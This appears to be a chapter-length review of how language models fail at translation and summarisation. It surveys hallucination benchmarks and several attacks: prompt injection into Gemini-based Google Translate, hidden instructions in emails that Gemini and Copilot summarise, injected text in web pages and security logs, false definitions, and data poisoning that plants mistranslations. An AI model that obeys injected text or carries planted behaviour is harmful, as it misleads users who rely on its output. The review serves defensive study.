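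Commercial language models need no such training, and very few subjects are entirely new to them. Rare terms are now the main difficulty. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts judged 60 machine translations of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. The models translated explanatory passages impressively well, but quality fell sharply as rare technical terms became more frequent.

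The highest hallucination rates reported for language models come from HalloMTBench, a deliberately difficult benchmark. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Tianjin University, tested 17 models on it. Most hallucinated on between 33% and 58% of the sentences, and ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO did so on 84%.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the team tested models only on sentences that at least one of four similar models had already failed on. Those four commercial models translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 widely used languages, producing about 16 million translations. Three other language models checked the results, and professional linguists reviewed every translation that at least two of the three had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 failures, about one in every 3,000 translations, and these cases make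 up the benchmark. A rate of 33% therefore means that a model failed on a third of these cases. Across the full set of translations, the failure rate was highest for texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24%.

The choice of judges also makes the ranking of the models uncertain. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had two of the three lowest hallucination rates. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in at least 93.68% of cases for every type of error. However, they measured this on the benchmark's own examples, which the judges had already flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations the judges missed.

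The benchmark also counts obvious failures, such as output in Chinese instead of Japanese. About two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language. Invented details are harder to spot. For example, the Chinese translation of an English sentence about getting a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs adds that the person bought it on Tmall, an online shop. Additions like this made up 69% of the hallucinations from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) likewise finds that language models add fluent text to translations that otherwise follow the source.

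All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, and more recent tests still find large differences between languages. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models, including GPT-5.4, on texts about COVID-19 in 36 languages. They called a system usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

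For major languages such as French, Arabic and Swahili, at least one system was usable in both directions. Results were much worse for the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities in 2020. Only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English, and only about half of the priority languages had one for translation into English. Some language models scored below 5 BLEU when translating into languages such as Dinka, which Bansal and colleagues take as a sign of hallucination. The thresholds for usability are rough, and the team checked them with human raters for only a few languages, but scores below 5 leave little doubt that the translations are unusable.

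Results can also change when the text stays the same. Google's chrF++ score from Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. A clinic that tested the service in 2023 would have had no warning of the drop.

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) examined whether the models' vocabularies could explain poor translations. They counted how many different tokens each model needed to represent 3,000 sentences in a language. For Arabic, one Qwen model used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew used especially low shares of the vocabulary in nearly all the models, and translations involving these languages had low COMET scores. Across language pairs, the correlation between a language's share and translation quality was between 0.47 and 0.72 for all but one model. This doesn't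 prove that low vocabulary use causes poor translation, because languages with few tokens usually also have little training text.

### Wrong labels and wrong translations

A classifier can be just as wrong about unfamiliar text. One trained on film reviews may well label the car review "The steering is unpredictable" as positive, because "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about steering. That is the only mistake it can make with this sentence, and anyone who reads the review can see that the label is wrong.

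The classifier also gives each label a probability. The company can label a few hundred car reviews by hand, find the confidence level above which errors are rare, and send reviews below that level to a person. This works only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the sentiment classifier that "Spotless" fooled was almost 100% confident in the wrong label.

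A translation model also computes probabilities, but they are harder to use as a measure of confidence than a classifier's. If a sentence has ten good translations and the model gives them equal probability, each gets at most 0.1, so a low probability doesn't mean that a translation is wrong. A high probability doesn't show that it is right either, since Wang and Sennrich found that, after the first few tokens, random medical sentences were about as probable as correct translations.

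People who need a translation usually can't read the source, so they can't check the result the way they could check a classifier's label. Koehn and Knowles warned that hallucinations would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text. A viewer would notice a sentence about kidney patients in a comedy's subtitles, but would have no reason to question a shop that the system had invented.

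Software can do some of the checking. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages, for training and testing detectors. But *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues) reports that existing detectors work much less well for languages with little data, where translation systems hallucinate most.

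## Google Translate answering instead of translating

On 12 December 2025, Google began using its Gemini language models to translate text in Google Translate. The rollout started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, said the change would improve the translation of idioms and slang. Less than two months later, users found that the new version sometimes answered a question in the source text instead of translating it.

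A Tumblr user entered a question in Chinese together with an English request to answer it, and discovered that Google Translate translated the question correctly but then wrote an answer in place of the translated request. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports reproducing this on 7 February with a desktop browser and a connection through Chicago. All the Tumblr user's examples worked except one that asked for an opinion about Google's founders, which the system refused to give. The system answered a question about whether it was conscious only about half the time.

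The attack worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. When the request was in French, German or Japanese instead of English, Google Translate translated it. Rewording the English request also made the attack fail, and the tester had no good explanation for this.

Several readers of the post could not get an answer, including one who tried on 10 February. Another got one on a desktop computer, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Google may have been running different translation models for different users and devices, so these failures don't show that it had fixed the problem.

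Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that only the new Advanced mode answered instead of translating, and that switching to Classic mode avoided the problem. Google had not commented by then and does not appear to have explained the behaviour or announced a fix since. According to the LessWrong post, Google had already excluded prompt injection from the AI flaws it pays people to report. On 26 February, Google introduced another update, which Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) describes as a step towards a more assistant-like product.

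Much of the interest came from the system answering "Yes" when asked if it was conscious. But it also answered that it was a teacher, and its description of its hair contained a placeholder to fill in. As one reader pointed out, these look like sample answers and reveal little about the model.

In these tests people tricked their own translator, which is mostly harmless, although The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that one user obtained dangerous instructions this way. Text written by a stranger poses a greater risk. For example, the translation of a landlord's letter could show a tenant a sentence about rent that is not in the visible letter. The LessWrong tester did not try the attack on web pages or whole documents, where it could reach many readers at once.

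### Instructions and text in one sequence

A dedicated translation model is trained only on texts paired with their translations. If the French text is a request to reply by Friday, the English text is the same request. The correct output is never a reply, so the model has little opportunity to learn to answer questions, although it can still hallucinate.

An instruction-following language model has also learned to carry out instructions in its prompt. The developer's command and the user's text reach it in one sequence, so it has to infer that "Translate this into English" is an instruction to follow and "Please reply by Friday" is text to translate. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, does not distinguish between the two. Developers can mark where the user's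 text begins, but the marker is also made of tokens, and the model needs training to treat what follows it as text to translate.

The LessWrong post is right that a model must understand both text to translate and text to obey. To translate "Please reply by Friday" into German, for example, a model has to represent it as a request, partly because German has formal and informal ways of addressing the reader. But the post's conclusion that a model can't tell the two kinds of text apart doesn't follow, because it's possible to understand an instruction without obeying it, as a court interpreter does when translating "Stand up".

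Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, found evidence that language models can also represent a command without following it. They studied attention heads, the many small units that each compute their own pattern of attention. For each head, they measured how much attention went to the developer's instruction and how much to the user's data just before the model began to write:

ρ = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

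If a head gives 60% of its attention to the instruction, 20% to the data and the rest to formatting tokens, ρ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Qin and colleagues then trained two simple classifiers on these ratios. The first predicted whether the data contained an injected command, and it separated clean texts from attacked ones perfectly. The second predicted whether the model would follow the command. Given one successful attack and one failed attack, the second classifier ranked the successful one as more dangerous 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. In one 8-billion-parameter model, detecting a command took about 10 heads, while predicting whether the model would follow it took between 100 and 300, and the two sets were largely different. These correlations don't prove that those heads cause the model to follow commands, but they suggest that a model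 can detect a command and still carry on translating.

### When larger models did worse

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested this kind of attack long before Google's change. They translated 817 factual questions from English into German, French, Romanian and Russian, and removed bad translations. For the attack, they added a sentence before each question instructing the model to answer it instead of translating it. The correct output was a translation of the whole text, including the added instruction.

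BLEU was a poor way to score the results. In one example, the reference translation is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation, "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?", scores 23. The answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scores 39, because it shares a longer run of words with the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark.

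One study tested six families of models, with between 61 million and 175 billion parameters. Without an attack, larger models generally did better. Under attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did best at a middle size when translating from English into German or French, and the largest did much worse. Asked to translate a question about why veins look blue, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters translated it into German. The version with 175 billion parameters answered it in German instead, and wrongly said that the blood in veins is rich in oxygen. A small model may resist such a command only because it can't carry it out.

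However, size alone did not determine whether a model translated correctly. Two later OpenAI models, with the same number of parameters as the largest InstructGPT, translated both the command and the question. Meta's larger Llama 2 models also did worse than the smaller ones when the prompt contained no sample translation, but adding one sample mostly removed this trend.

Models were more likely to answer when the source was in English. Without an attack, 90% of outputs ended with a question mark when translating from German into English, compared with 73% from English into German. With an attack, the figures were 63% and 49%. The averages are not strictly comparable, because two of the model families translated only from English. Sun and Miceli-Barone nevertheless report a consistent effect across models, and suggest that a question is more distracting in a model's strongest language.

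Checking for a question mark is a crude test of whether a model translated a question. Some Llama 2 models repeated the English question without translating it, which counted as a success even though their BLEU scores were below 10. Some of Google's T5 models produced only blank space, which counted as a failure, as if they had obeyed the attacker. Sun and Miceli-Barone checked samples by hand and did not treat either pattern as a real effect of model size.

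### Tests on competition systems

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extended the experiment to the systems in that year's WMT competition. Besides the direct command, they used texts that appeared to complete one translation and then set a new task. Some of these included a sample answer, and some used JSON, a format in which programs exchange data. A language model judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. It classified the following shares as answers:

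| Attack | General language models | Language models adapted for translation | Commercial services | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Direct command | 46% | 26% | 14% | 22% |
| New task | 39% | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| New task with sample answer | 36% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| New task in JSON | 13% | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| New task with sample answer in JSON | 22% | 10% | 6% | 14% |

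The general language models often answered instead of translating, even though each prompt included four sample translations. Further training on translation seems to have reduced the problem but did not remove it. The "other" group included encoder-decoder models and systems of unknown design, so its results don't show that dedicated translators follow instructions in the text. Even without an attack, the judge counted about 6% of outputs as answers, and some of those judgments may be wrong.

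With a sample answer in JSON, the general models answered 22% of the time and translated only 47% of the time. Most of the remaining outputs were irrelevant text. The low answer rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who only wants to stop a translation does not need the model to answer.

Commercial services resisted the direct command best, with 76% of outputs judged to be translations. These were anonymous services from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about Google's Gemini version. In the two language pairs that did not include English, the commercial services' performance dropped most when the attack was in English. English was also the only language in which the LessWrong tester's requests worked.

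### Newer models, with and without an attacker

A translator can answer a question in the text instead of translating it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, gave six language models ordinary tasks on texts that contained questions or instructions. The texts to be translated included maths problems, programming requests and passages followed by a question. Another language model checked whether the output preserved the form of the original.

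Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly translated 92% of the maths problems, compared with 58% for the version with 8 billion. But when a long passage ended with a question about it, the larger model translated only 9% of cases correctly and the smaller one none. A teacher translating a reading exercise could therefore get back the answer instead of the exercise. Telling the models to ignore instructions in the text helped only partly. The larger model did better on every kind of text in this test, unlike the largest models in some of Sun and Miceli-Barone's experiments.

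Qin and colleagues' results may explain why studies disagree about the effect of model size. They tested six open models on translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and sentiment classification, using six prompts of increasing strength. The strongest prompt repeated the task after the user's text and included an explicit safety warning. They predicted the share of attacks each combination would resist, and the predictions closely tracked the measured success of the attacks.

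With the weakest prompt, the average score over the four tasks fell as Qwen3 models got larger, from 0.42 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.36 at 8 billion and 0.21 at 32 billion. With the strongest prompt, it rose from 0.52 to 0.81 and then 0.84 across the same sizes. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following any instructions they receive, which helps the attacker when the developer's prompt is vague and the developer when it is firm.

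Translation was the least robust of the four tasks, which included sentiment classification. Averaged over the six models, the translation score was 0.27 with the weakest prompt and only 0.49 with the strongest, compared with 0.62 and 0.83 for reading comprehension. One likely reason is that a reading-comprehension prompt already instructs the model to treat the passage as a source of information, whereas a translator has to reproduce every sentence, including the attacker's.

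### False definitions in the prompt

Some translation systems look up difficult phrases and add their definitions to the prompt. If a definition is wrong, the model may wrongly rely on it. This differs from following an injected instruction, because the definition contains no command and the developer intended the model to use it. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could make this mistake, because avoiding it also requires judging whether the data is true.

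Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exposing the Cracks* with idioms in ten language pairs. One was the Finnish "kankkulan kaivoon" (literally "to Kankkula's well"), which means "down the drain". The prompt gave the correct meaning, a literal translation, an altered literal translation or the opposite meaning (here "to good use"). A language model rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3, and its ratings agreed well with human linguists'.

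They ran one model, Qwen3-8B, with and without a reasoning stage before the translation:

| Meaning in the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Literal | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Altered literal | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Reasoning made the damage worse. The model often contradicted the false definition in its written reasoning, then used the definition anyway. Sun and colleagues call this rationalising, and suggest that training may have rewarded agreement with the prompt over accuracy. They also found that a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, concentrated more probability on the words it chose when the definition was false, so a developer could not rely on low confidence to catch the error.

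Training on false definitions paired with correct translations made that model more resistant to them, but it translated less well when given correct definitions. From French into English, its score with opposite meanings rose from 0.7 to 1.8, while its score with correct meanings fell from 2.5 to 2.2. From Hindi, the first score rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and the second fell from 2.1 to 1.7. After this training, the scores with opposite meanings were about the same as with no definition. The model had apparently learned to give definitions less weight, whether they were true or false.

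More recent models also rely heavily on definitions in the prompt. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, false English meanings for 150 common Chinese nouns. For example, the prompt might define the word for "programmer" as "apple". The models used the false meaning in 75% of translations. Some prompts told them to use it or presented it as part of a game, so this figure is not an error rate. When the prompt told them to ignore new definitions, they still used the false meaning 60% of the time.

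Larger models adopted false meanings more often than smaller ones in all four families Wu, Court and Elsner compared. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the definition lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%, with the biggest drop in sentences where the false meaning made little sense. Reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at following the instruction to ignore the definition, but two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on used the false meaning almost every time.

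## Summaries steered by text hidden in the source

On 10 July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products, disclosed an attack on the email summaries in Google's Gemini assistant. As Figueroa (2025) explains in *Phishing For Gemini*, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The recipient can't see the instruction, but Gemini receives it with the rest of the email. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini follows the instruction and adds a warning that the recipient's password is no longer safe, with a phone number to call. The warning looks as if it came from Google, and whoever answers the phone can ask for the password.

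The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's text in one sequence, as it did when Google Translate answered questions. The attacker also presented the instruction as an administrator's order, which Figueroa thinks made Gemini prioritise it.

Google said it had "deployed numerous strong defenses" and had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in an attack (Kovacs, *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). A week after the disclosure, Johnivan (2025) wrote in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* that 0DIN and the researcher who found the flaw knew of no verified cases either. Some of Google's safeguards were not yet fully in place.

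Google had described those safeguards a month earlier, in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). A classifier checks emails and files for malicious instructions and filters them out, and Google adds reminders around the remaining text to keep Gemini on the user's task. Another safeguard removes suspicious links from the summary, but would not have stopped this attack, which used a phone number. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now collects new attacks, generates variations on them, and uses these to retrain and test its defences. Gavish reports that fewer attacks succeed as a result but gives no figures.

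Google also declined to fix a related attack that uses invisible characters. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that the company considers the attack social engineering, or tricking the user, rather than a security flaw.

### Why attackers would target a summary

People who read a summary can usually check it against the source, unlike most people who need a translation. But they have little reason to, because the point of a summary is to avoid reading the source. Only readers who open the email and compare it with the summary will notice that the email doesn't mention a password.

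Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* argues that people trust an assistant's summary more than the email itself. The security company did not test this on users, but it did test Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot refused to summarise a short email with an obvious injected instruction. When the email was longer and more natural, the summary button in Outlook sometimes produced a normal summary, while Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, added the attacker's text to its summary. In some cases Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into a link in the summary that could send them to the attacker if clicked. Microsoft reproduced the attack in January 2026 and finished distributing a fix on 11 March.

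Hidden text can make a summariser leave out facts, which readers are less likely to notice than an unexpected warning. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a test by the security company Forcepoint on an unprotected email summariser. According to ReversingLabs, the model received 1,009 characters, of which 472 were invisible to the recipient. The hidden text instructed the model to summarise only that text and to mention neither the instruction nor the real message. The resulting summaries gave false information and left out everything the recipient could have read in the email. Because the test covered only one summariser, and it had no defences, the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

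Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at OWASP, told ReversingLabs that criminals were experimenting with such attacks but that there was no evidence of routine, large-scale use in email. Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden instructions by searching email for invisible characters. Matches rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, but the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an assistant. Spammers had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to stop filters from recognising them. They were attacking a classifier with a technique known from attacks on generators, but Microsoft's other checks still caught over 99% of the messages.

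According to SecurityWeek, Google scanned archived web pages for hidden instructions and found that most matches were harmless examples in research papers and articles about security. The genuine ones included pranks, attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away, and some malicious attacks.

### The same attacks on a classifier and a summariser

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave one language model the same kinds of attacked security logs to classify and to summarise. These logs record requests to a company's computers, and some security teams now use language models to read them. A log stores details that the sender of a request chose, such as the username they tried, so an attacker can leave a message for the model in the record of the attack.

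Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 logs for each task, including 120 malicious ones with signs of activity such as password attacks and attempts to break into databases. They added injected text to one field of each malicious log. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then labelled or summarised every log.

The researchers tried four kinds of injection. One was a direct command to disregard earlier instructions, and another claimed to come from someone with authority, such as a security manager. The third imitated the structure of the document, so that the log seemed to end and a verdict seemed to follow. The last disguised a command as encoded data. An attack on classification succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log benign. An attack on summarisation succeeded if the model's summary showed that it had accepted the instruction, left out or played down the malicious activity,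 or wrongly concluded that the log was harmless.

| Attack | Classification, no defence | Summary, no defence | Classification, constrained output | Summary, constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 33% | 24% |
| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 16% | 38% |
| Disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 21% | 38% | 12% | 16% |

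The attack that imitates structure accounts for nearly all the difference between the undefended averages. One likely reason is that a summariser is supposed to pick out a document's conclusions, so a forged verdict at the end looks like what it should report. False authority worked better against classification, even though the criterion for summaries was broader. Most of these rates have a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points, which is too small to explain either gap.

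Constrained output limits the model to a fixed set of labels or, for summaries, to prewritten forms. The summariser then works much like a classifier, and the two averages move closer. An attacker can no longer insert a phone number, but can still influence which form the model chooses. The company also loses most of the detail that made a summary useful.

Two other defences acted on the input. Marking each field with tags and telling the model that the contents were untrusted lowered the success rate of imitated-structure attacks on summaries from 96% to 75%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 27%, compared with 38% for constrained output with the same tags. But the filter recognises particular phrases, and an attacker could look for others. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless logs per test to catch defences that label everything malicious, but they report results only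 for the malicious logs, so the false alarm rates are unknown.

### What counts as a compromised summary

The 96% depends on the broad definition of success. Pandey and Bhujang also counted how often a summary explicitly labelled the log benign, which was 0% for imitated structure without defences. The average over all four attacks was about 2%, compared with 21% for classification. Summarisation therefore looks nearly twice as vulnerable as classification under the broad definition, but far less vulnerable when only explicit labels count.

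The narrow measure misses real failures. A summary that describes an attempted break-in as routine traffic can mislead a security team without using any label. In the one example that Pandey and Bhujang print, the summary even states that the log "has been classified as benign", which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero unless they counted only labels in a particular format.

The broad measure could instead overcount compromised summaries, because every summary leaves things out and whether one describes an attack too mildly is partly a matter of taste. Pandey and Bhujang report no check by human readers and no test on malicious logs without injected text. However, the attack disguised as encoded data serves as a rough control, because its injected text had no effect on the model. None of the 120 summaries from that attack counted as compromised, so ordinary omissions can't explain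 the 96%.

Some of the gap is real, because a classifier has to give a label, whereas a summariser can fail by omitting the one line that matters. But the 96% rate covers any of several failures and the 17% rate covers only one wrong label, so comparing them does not show that summarisation is five to six times as easy to attack. A fairer test would show people either the label or the summary and record whether they decide to investigate.

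*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) scored every attack by how well the model carried out the attacker's task in place of the user's. Attacks worked about equally well whichever task the user had set, including summarisation and spam detection. The attacker's choice of task mattered more, with an average score of 0.89 when the injected command was to label sentiment and 0.34 when it was to write a summary. By this measure a summariser isn't unusually easy to take over, but it doesn't count omissions.

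Pandey and Bhujang's study is also small, and used artificial logs and one older model. Results of this kind go out of date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted that direct commands would succeed against an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate was 0%. Newer models may well resist imitated structure too, or fail against attacks these tests did not include.

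### Hidden text in web pages

Web pages contain text that visitors never see, such as programmers' comments and descriptions for search engines. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 141 pages and made a second version of each with an instruction hidden in one of eight places, chosen at random. They gave two language models each page's code and visible text, asked for a one-paragraph summary, and judged by hand whether the instruction had worked.

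It worked on 41 of 140 pages for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 for Google's Gemma 9B (16%). All the successes came from four hiding places:

| Where the instruction was | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Page description for search engines | 17 | 6 |
| Programmer's comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |

In the published example, the instruction made the model summarise a page of customer reviews in the style of a pirate. The summary was still accurate, and a reader would know at once that something was wrong. The success rate of instructions that change style may not apply to instructions that add false warnings or leave out facts. A model might follow those less often, and a reader would be less likely to notice their effects.

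Verma and Yadav also compared the summaries of the clean and altered pages automatically. The average similarity in meaning was about 0.70 for both models, which they took as a sign of substantial change. But they did not measure how much two summaries of the same clean page differ. Llama followed the hidden instructions almost twice as often as Gemma but had nearly the same similarity score, so the scores probably reflect mostly ordinary variation in wording.

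Hidden text is easier to defend against than injection in general. Wilson points out that software can look for text a recipient can't see, and doesn't have to decide whether that text is a malicious command. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and read the text from it, which leaves out anything invisible. A summariser that worked from such a picture would not receive the hidden instruction in the Gemini attack, but it would still be exposed to visible instructions, such as those in the security logs or one buried on page 40 of a report. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that instructions in uploaded documents produced biased summaries and made-up claims on several popular platforms.

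### Checking sources against one another

A search engine that summarises several web pages can compare them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes scoring each page by how well it agrees with the others, and leaving out low-scoring pages before writing the final summary.

To judge a page, a language model first summarises other pages and splits the result into separate claims. It then decides whether each page supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. The page under judgement has no part in producing the claims, so its author can't choose the questions. For page i, another page j and claim k, the score is

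S(rᵢₖ, rⱼₖ) − S(rᵢₗ, rⱼₘ)

Here r is a page's position on a claim, and l and m are two other claims. S is 1 if both positions are "supports" or both are "contradicts", and 0 otherwise. The system averages S over all claims and all other pages.

The second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the content. If two pages contradict every claim, they agree on all of them, but they also agree on mismatched pairs, such as one page's position on the weather and the other's on museum opening hours, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims are true and two careful pages judge them all correctly, they agree on every claim but on only half of the mismatched pairs, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If nine claims in ten are true, the mismatched pairs agree 82% of the time and the same two pages score only 0.18. The threshold for keeping a page therefore has to be low, and Jiang and colleagues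 set it at 0.06.

They tested the method on two sets of questions, Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, and ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news and drugs. For each question, a language model wrote seven pages. Four were accurate and detailed, one was accurate but very short, one was false, and one was false and also contained injected instructions. These are the shares of final summaries that answered the question correctly:

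| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary with an instruction to use only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Summary of claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Summary of pages that pass the scoring | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Two bad pages out of seven were enough to make most ordinary summaries wrong. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the injected instructions from that of the false article. The scoring can also penalise honest authors. The short but accurate page had an average score below the threshold on both sets of questions, because a page that addresses few claims has few chances to match the other pages.

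Jiang and colleagues then added four pages that contradicted every claim. Their scoring gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 9.5% when they scored pages by simple agreement with the majority. However, they had lowered the threshold to 0.01 for this test. The accurate pages scored only about 0.03 on average and would have failed the usual threshold. People running a search engine would not know in advance which threshold to use.

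Colluding pages are also easiest for this score to detect when they contradict everything. Sites that repeat the same detailed false story would support some claims and contradict others, as honest sites do, and their agreement with one another would raise their scores. The mathematical guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the other pages are, on average, informative about the truth.

In a small test on 43 questions, using real web pages to some of which a model had added instructions, the method raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9%. Pages with injected instructions had by far the lowest average score, 0.02. Misleading pages without instructions averaged 0.047, just below the 0.049 for the lowest-scoring group of accurate pages, so the method was much better at excluding injections than plain falsehoods.

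The scoring costs about seven cents per question, which is a lot for a search engine, though Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of questions to build a reputation for each source. The scoring can't protect the summary of a single email, because there are no other sources to compare the email with.

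## Summarisers and translators corrupted through training data

Data poisoning can affect every document the model processes afterwards, including ones the attacker has never seen, whereas hidden text affects only the document that contains it.

An attacker can poison a classifier by mislabelling training examples, for instance by marking a hostile review as positive. A summariser is trained on articles paired with summaries, and a planted summary can be slanted even when every statement in it is accurate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, point out that an attacker can't slant a classifier in this way. If only one label is right, a poisoned classifier can't give an answer that is both correct and different from a clean one's. An article has many acceptable summaries, so an attacker can teach a summariser to prefer the flattering ones.

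Some poisoning depends on a trigger, a word or phrase in the input that switches on the planted behaviour. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests won't reveal the poisoning. The trigger can be an odd string that the attacker adds to the input, or a common name that other people will write anyway. Poisoning without a trigger shifts the model's behaviour in general, for example by making all its summaries more negative. It affects more users, but developers are more likely to notice it.

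### Planting a mistranslation

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, trained a German-English model to translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". They replaced "help" with "stop" in the English half of correct sentence pairs, then added the altered pairs to about 200,000 pairs from transcripts of talks. With 16 altered pairs, the model wrote the wrong phrase in more than 60% of test sentences. It still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly when they occurred separately.

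An attacker could get altered translation pairs into a training set by publishing them on the web. Xu and colleagues inserted such pairs into copies of bilingual news pages from the UN refugee agency, then ran a widely used program for collecting translated sentences on the pages. The program accepted 35% of the altered pairs, compared with 42% of the correct versions. Its filter is meant to remove poor translations, and one wrong word in an otherwise good translation has little effect on the result.

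The 16 pairs were enough partly because the training data contained no correct translation of the phrase. To test a harder case, Xu and colleagues trained the winning design from the 2019 WMT competition on 29.6 million pairs and tried to make it translate "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". The data contained 6,356 examples of the word translated correctly.

| Planted pairs | Attack success | BLEU on ordinary test |
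|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The attack succeeded about half the time with 2,048 planted pairs, or 0.007% of the data, and BLEU scores did not reveal it. In the smaller experiments, BLEU on sentences about immigrants rose as more pairs were planted, because the rest of each pair was a good translation on the right subject, so a developer might conclude that the poisoned website was a useful source.

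Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. Poisoning this stage took far fewer pairs. The attack on the competition winner succeeded almost 80% of the time with 32 planted pairs. When Xu and colleagues instead poisoned a smaller model's first round of training and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the average success rate was at most 3%.

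Translation models also learn from text in a single language, through back-translation. The developer takes English sentences, has another model translate them into German, and trains the German-English model on the resulting pairs, so an attacker only has to publish English sentences. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, planted sentences that called Einstein "dopey Albert Einstein". If the English-German model translates "dopey", the pair is accurate and does little harm. But if it leaves the word out, the insult appears only in the English, and the German-English model learns to add it when translating the name.

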